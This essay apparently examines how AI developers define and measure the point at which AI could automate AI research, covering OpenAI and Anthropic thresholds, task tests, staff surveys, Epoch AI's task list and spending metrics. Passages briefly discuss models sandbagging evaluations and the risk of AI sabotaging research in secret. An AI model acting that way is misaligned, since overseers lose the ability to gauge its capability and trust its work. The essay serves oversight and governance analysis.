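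OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. A model reaches the lower one, called High, if its effect is like "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. This describes help for the existing staff, so a model could reach High without being able to replace anyone. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI has to meet a higher standard of security.

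At the upper level, called Critical, AI research is fully automatic. OpenAI gives two alternative signs of this. The "leading indicator" is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The "lagging indicator" is that improvements as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 take a fifth of the time they took in 2024, and that this pace lasts several months. OpenAI promises to halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

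Before 2025, OpenAI treated self-improvement as part of a broader category called model autonomy. It placed o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under the 2025 version of its framework, below High. In November 2026, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High but not GPT-6.2 Sol, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The framework may soon change again, since Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it.

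### When a model passes the test

In 2025, Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached either of its thresholds by testing it on tasks. It considered a model below both if the model could not yet do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

Task tests are well suited to showing that a model can't replace a researcher. Researchers have to be able to do a day's programming, so a model that fails a test of this can't replace one. Once models pass, the test no longer helps developers decide whether they could do the job, because they may still be unable to choose a worthwhile experiment.

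In early 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 above the longest task in Anthropic's range. Anthropic still judged that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. But it wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, the company also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

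Harder tasks could make the old method useful again for a while. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing tests cover software engineering, and calls for more tests of generating research ideas and choosing between them. A model that did badly on these could not replace a researcher, however well it programmed. But models may learn to recognise a test and do worse on purpose. OpenAI's framework calls this sandbagging and says the company should then assume the model is more capable than its score suggests.

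### Asking the staff

When tests can't rule out that a model could replace a researcher, a developer can ask the people who work with it. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how they use AI and how much more productive it makes them at each kind of task. A company could then compare teams to see, for example, whether AI helps safety researchers as much as those who make models more capable. Such surveys are cheap, and the respondents know parts of the job that no benchmark includes.

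Surveys of a few people can easily mislead, however. Suppose a developer asks 20 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and two say yes. Those two might be wrong, or they might have found a way to use the model that the other 18 haven't tried. Experience with the same tools can vary widely within one company. At OpenAI, the median researcher by agent use spends more than $600 a day on agents, while one at the 90th percentile spends more than $7,000. A majority vote could therefore reflect how most people use a model rather than what it can do.

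The staff also have a stake in the answer. If they say yes, their employer may have to delay a product or pay for better security, and employees who own shares could lose money. Others may enjoy working with AI and overrate it, or find it unpleasant to say that a machine could do a colleague's job. An anonymous survey run by outsiders would reduce the pressure from the employer, but respondents' shares and relationships with colleagues could still affect their answers.

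The question is hard to word clearly. "Could this model replace an entry-level researcher?" might refer to the model as it is today or after three months of work on its scaffold. "Replace" might mean doing everything a junior colleague did last week or holding the job for a year. If readers could misunderstand a threshold that Anthropic wrote carefully, researchers answering a short survey can probably misunderstand this question too.

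Asking what share of the work AI could do is clearer than asking whether it could replace a researcher, but the answer to one doesn't settle the other. Many Anthropic staff told Sacher and colleagues they expect AI to be able to do four-fifths of the work by 2030. Even then, the remaining fifth might be the part for which the company most needs a person.

Chan and colleagues also propose a more objective but more expensive method. People working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI would all attempt the same research tasks. If the mixed teams did no better than the AI alone, the researchers would no longer be adding anything to those tasks. But someone would still have to choose the tasks, so this method can also leave out part of the job.

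### The automated research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had achieved an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence came mostly from the company's records of how its staff used AI agents.

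By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the figure had been less than one. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Staff were asking fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help, apparently because agents were answering their questions instead.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the 3.1 workdays as research output, but the figure measures only how long the agents ran. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds a full workday to the figure. The number of experiments is also an uncertain guide, because OpenAI had much more computing power than in early 2025 and could have run more experiments even without agents.

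Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how agents did on tasks researchers gave them, excluding uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

These results are compatible with the definition of an intern, which allows for human direction, but they fall well short of fully automating even a junior job. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded itself. The definition also leaves the hardest parts of the job to someone else, who has to decide what is worth investigating and turn it into a well-defined task. OpenAI also aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research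 questions, so it would have to do much of what the intern leaves to people.

### More than sixty tasks instead of fifteen

A detailed list of research tasks could show which ones people still have to do. The closest occupation in O*NET, computer and information research scientists, has 15 tasks, and the first, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI researcher does. In June, Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposed a list of more than sixty tasks.

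The tasks fall into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing research, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analysing results, and communicating them. Epoch AI split a task if AI was likely to take over its parts at very different times. It then rated how far current AI automates each task.

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up |
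| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, with a person supervising |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The list of tasks includes work that benchmarks usually don't measure, such as deciding whether to continue a project. It also makes claims of progress easier to interpret, because a reader can see which tasks a new model has and hasn't affected.

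OpenAI has already used the six categories to sort the text that its agents produce. Between January and August 2026, the amount of text grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the total. This is weak evidence that people still make the plans, because planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines.

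Average ratings could be misleading too. Suppose AI fully automates 57 of 60 tasks, for a rating of 5 on each, and gets a 1 on the other three. The average is 4.8 out of 5, but the three tasks may be choosing the question, noticing that an experiment has gone wrong and deciding whether to believe the result. A company would still need people for these, although perhaps far fewer than before.

A more detailed list of tasks improves on O*NET but shares some of its weaknesses. People wrote it by looking at existing work, so it may omit tasks they missed and tasks that will appear only as AI does more of the research. Rating each task separately also can't show whether an AI could combine the tasks into a research programme.

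The list may also include tasks that an AI would not have to do. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo summarising the main findings, which AI systems might not need if they could share their findings in other ways. More seriously, AI might make progress by methods unlike those of human researchers, and a list of human tasks could then miss the change completely.

### Measuring automation from a company's records

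Companies can also look for automation in their own data, without first listing every task. Chan and colleagues, in research led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose 14 metrics. Besides tests and surveys, these include how researchers spend their time, how many researchers the company employs, and how often AI-generated work turns out to be faulty.

One of the simplest metrics is the share of research spending that goes on computing power:

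$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{spending on computing}}{\text{total research spending}}$$

If a company spends $800 million on computing and $200 million on everything else, computing makes up 80% of its spending. A rise to 90% could mean AI was doing work people used to do. It could also mean chips had become more expensive or the company was training a larger model. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using several metrics together. Automation would be a more likely explanation if the number of researchers and the time they spent on experiments were also falling while the number of experiments grew.

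They also suggest that companies list what AI may do without a person's approval. An AI that may only propose experiments has a different role from one that may also start them, spend the computing budget and change the code for training its successor. The list shows how much of the researcher's job the company has handed over, but not how well the AI does it.

Many of these figures are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report some of them confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry-wide totals. This would also let someone other than the developer check the evidence. At present, Anthropic promises an outside review of its risk report if a model crosses its research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out significant information. But Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

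### Why a late warning is dangerous

A developer that relies on task tests can miss that AI is taking over research. This may happen because the tests leave out a skill, or because many copies of a model make progress in a way that no task resembles. Evidence from the job itself avoids this problem but may arrive too late. For example, the number of researchers may not fall until the company has relied on AI for months.

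AI could advance a lot before OpenAI's lagging indicator confirms that progress has accelerated. If "several months" means three, and AI progresses at five times its 2024 pace, the confirmation comes only after what would have been 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The developer would then have to start strengthening its safeguards for models much more capable than those it had when the acceleration began.

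In a related criticism, the essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that a fivefold acceleration is too permissive compared with the doubling in Anthropic's policy, and that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or "several months". It proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that a model has a 50% time horizon of two months on METR's tasks.

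That rule would be clearer and might give an earlier warning, but it would make a safety decision depend on tasks again. METR would also need tasks much longer than the week-long ones that GPT-6 Astra can now finish.

OpenAI's leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, is meant to warn the company before progress accelerates. But to recognise one, the company would need a test of the whole job or enough experience of the AI doing it. A lower threshold would allow more time to develop that test or gain that experience. Anthropic's entry-level researcher could have been such a threshold, and Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding precautions.

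Another threshold in Version 3.4 depends partly on the access a company gives an AI, not on whether the AI could replace researchers. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable of damaging sabotage. Judging what a system could do in secret is still difficult, but a company can find out within a day what access it has given an AI, even if it takes months to learn whether the AI can do a researcher's job.
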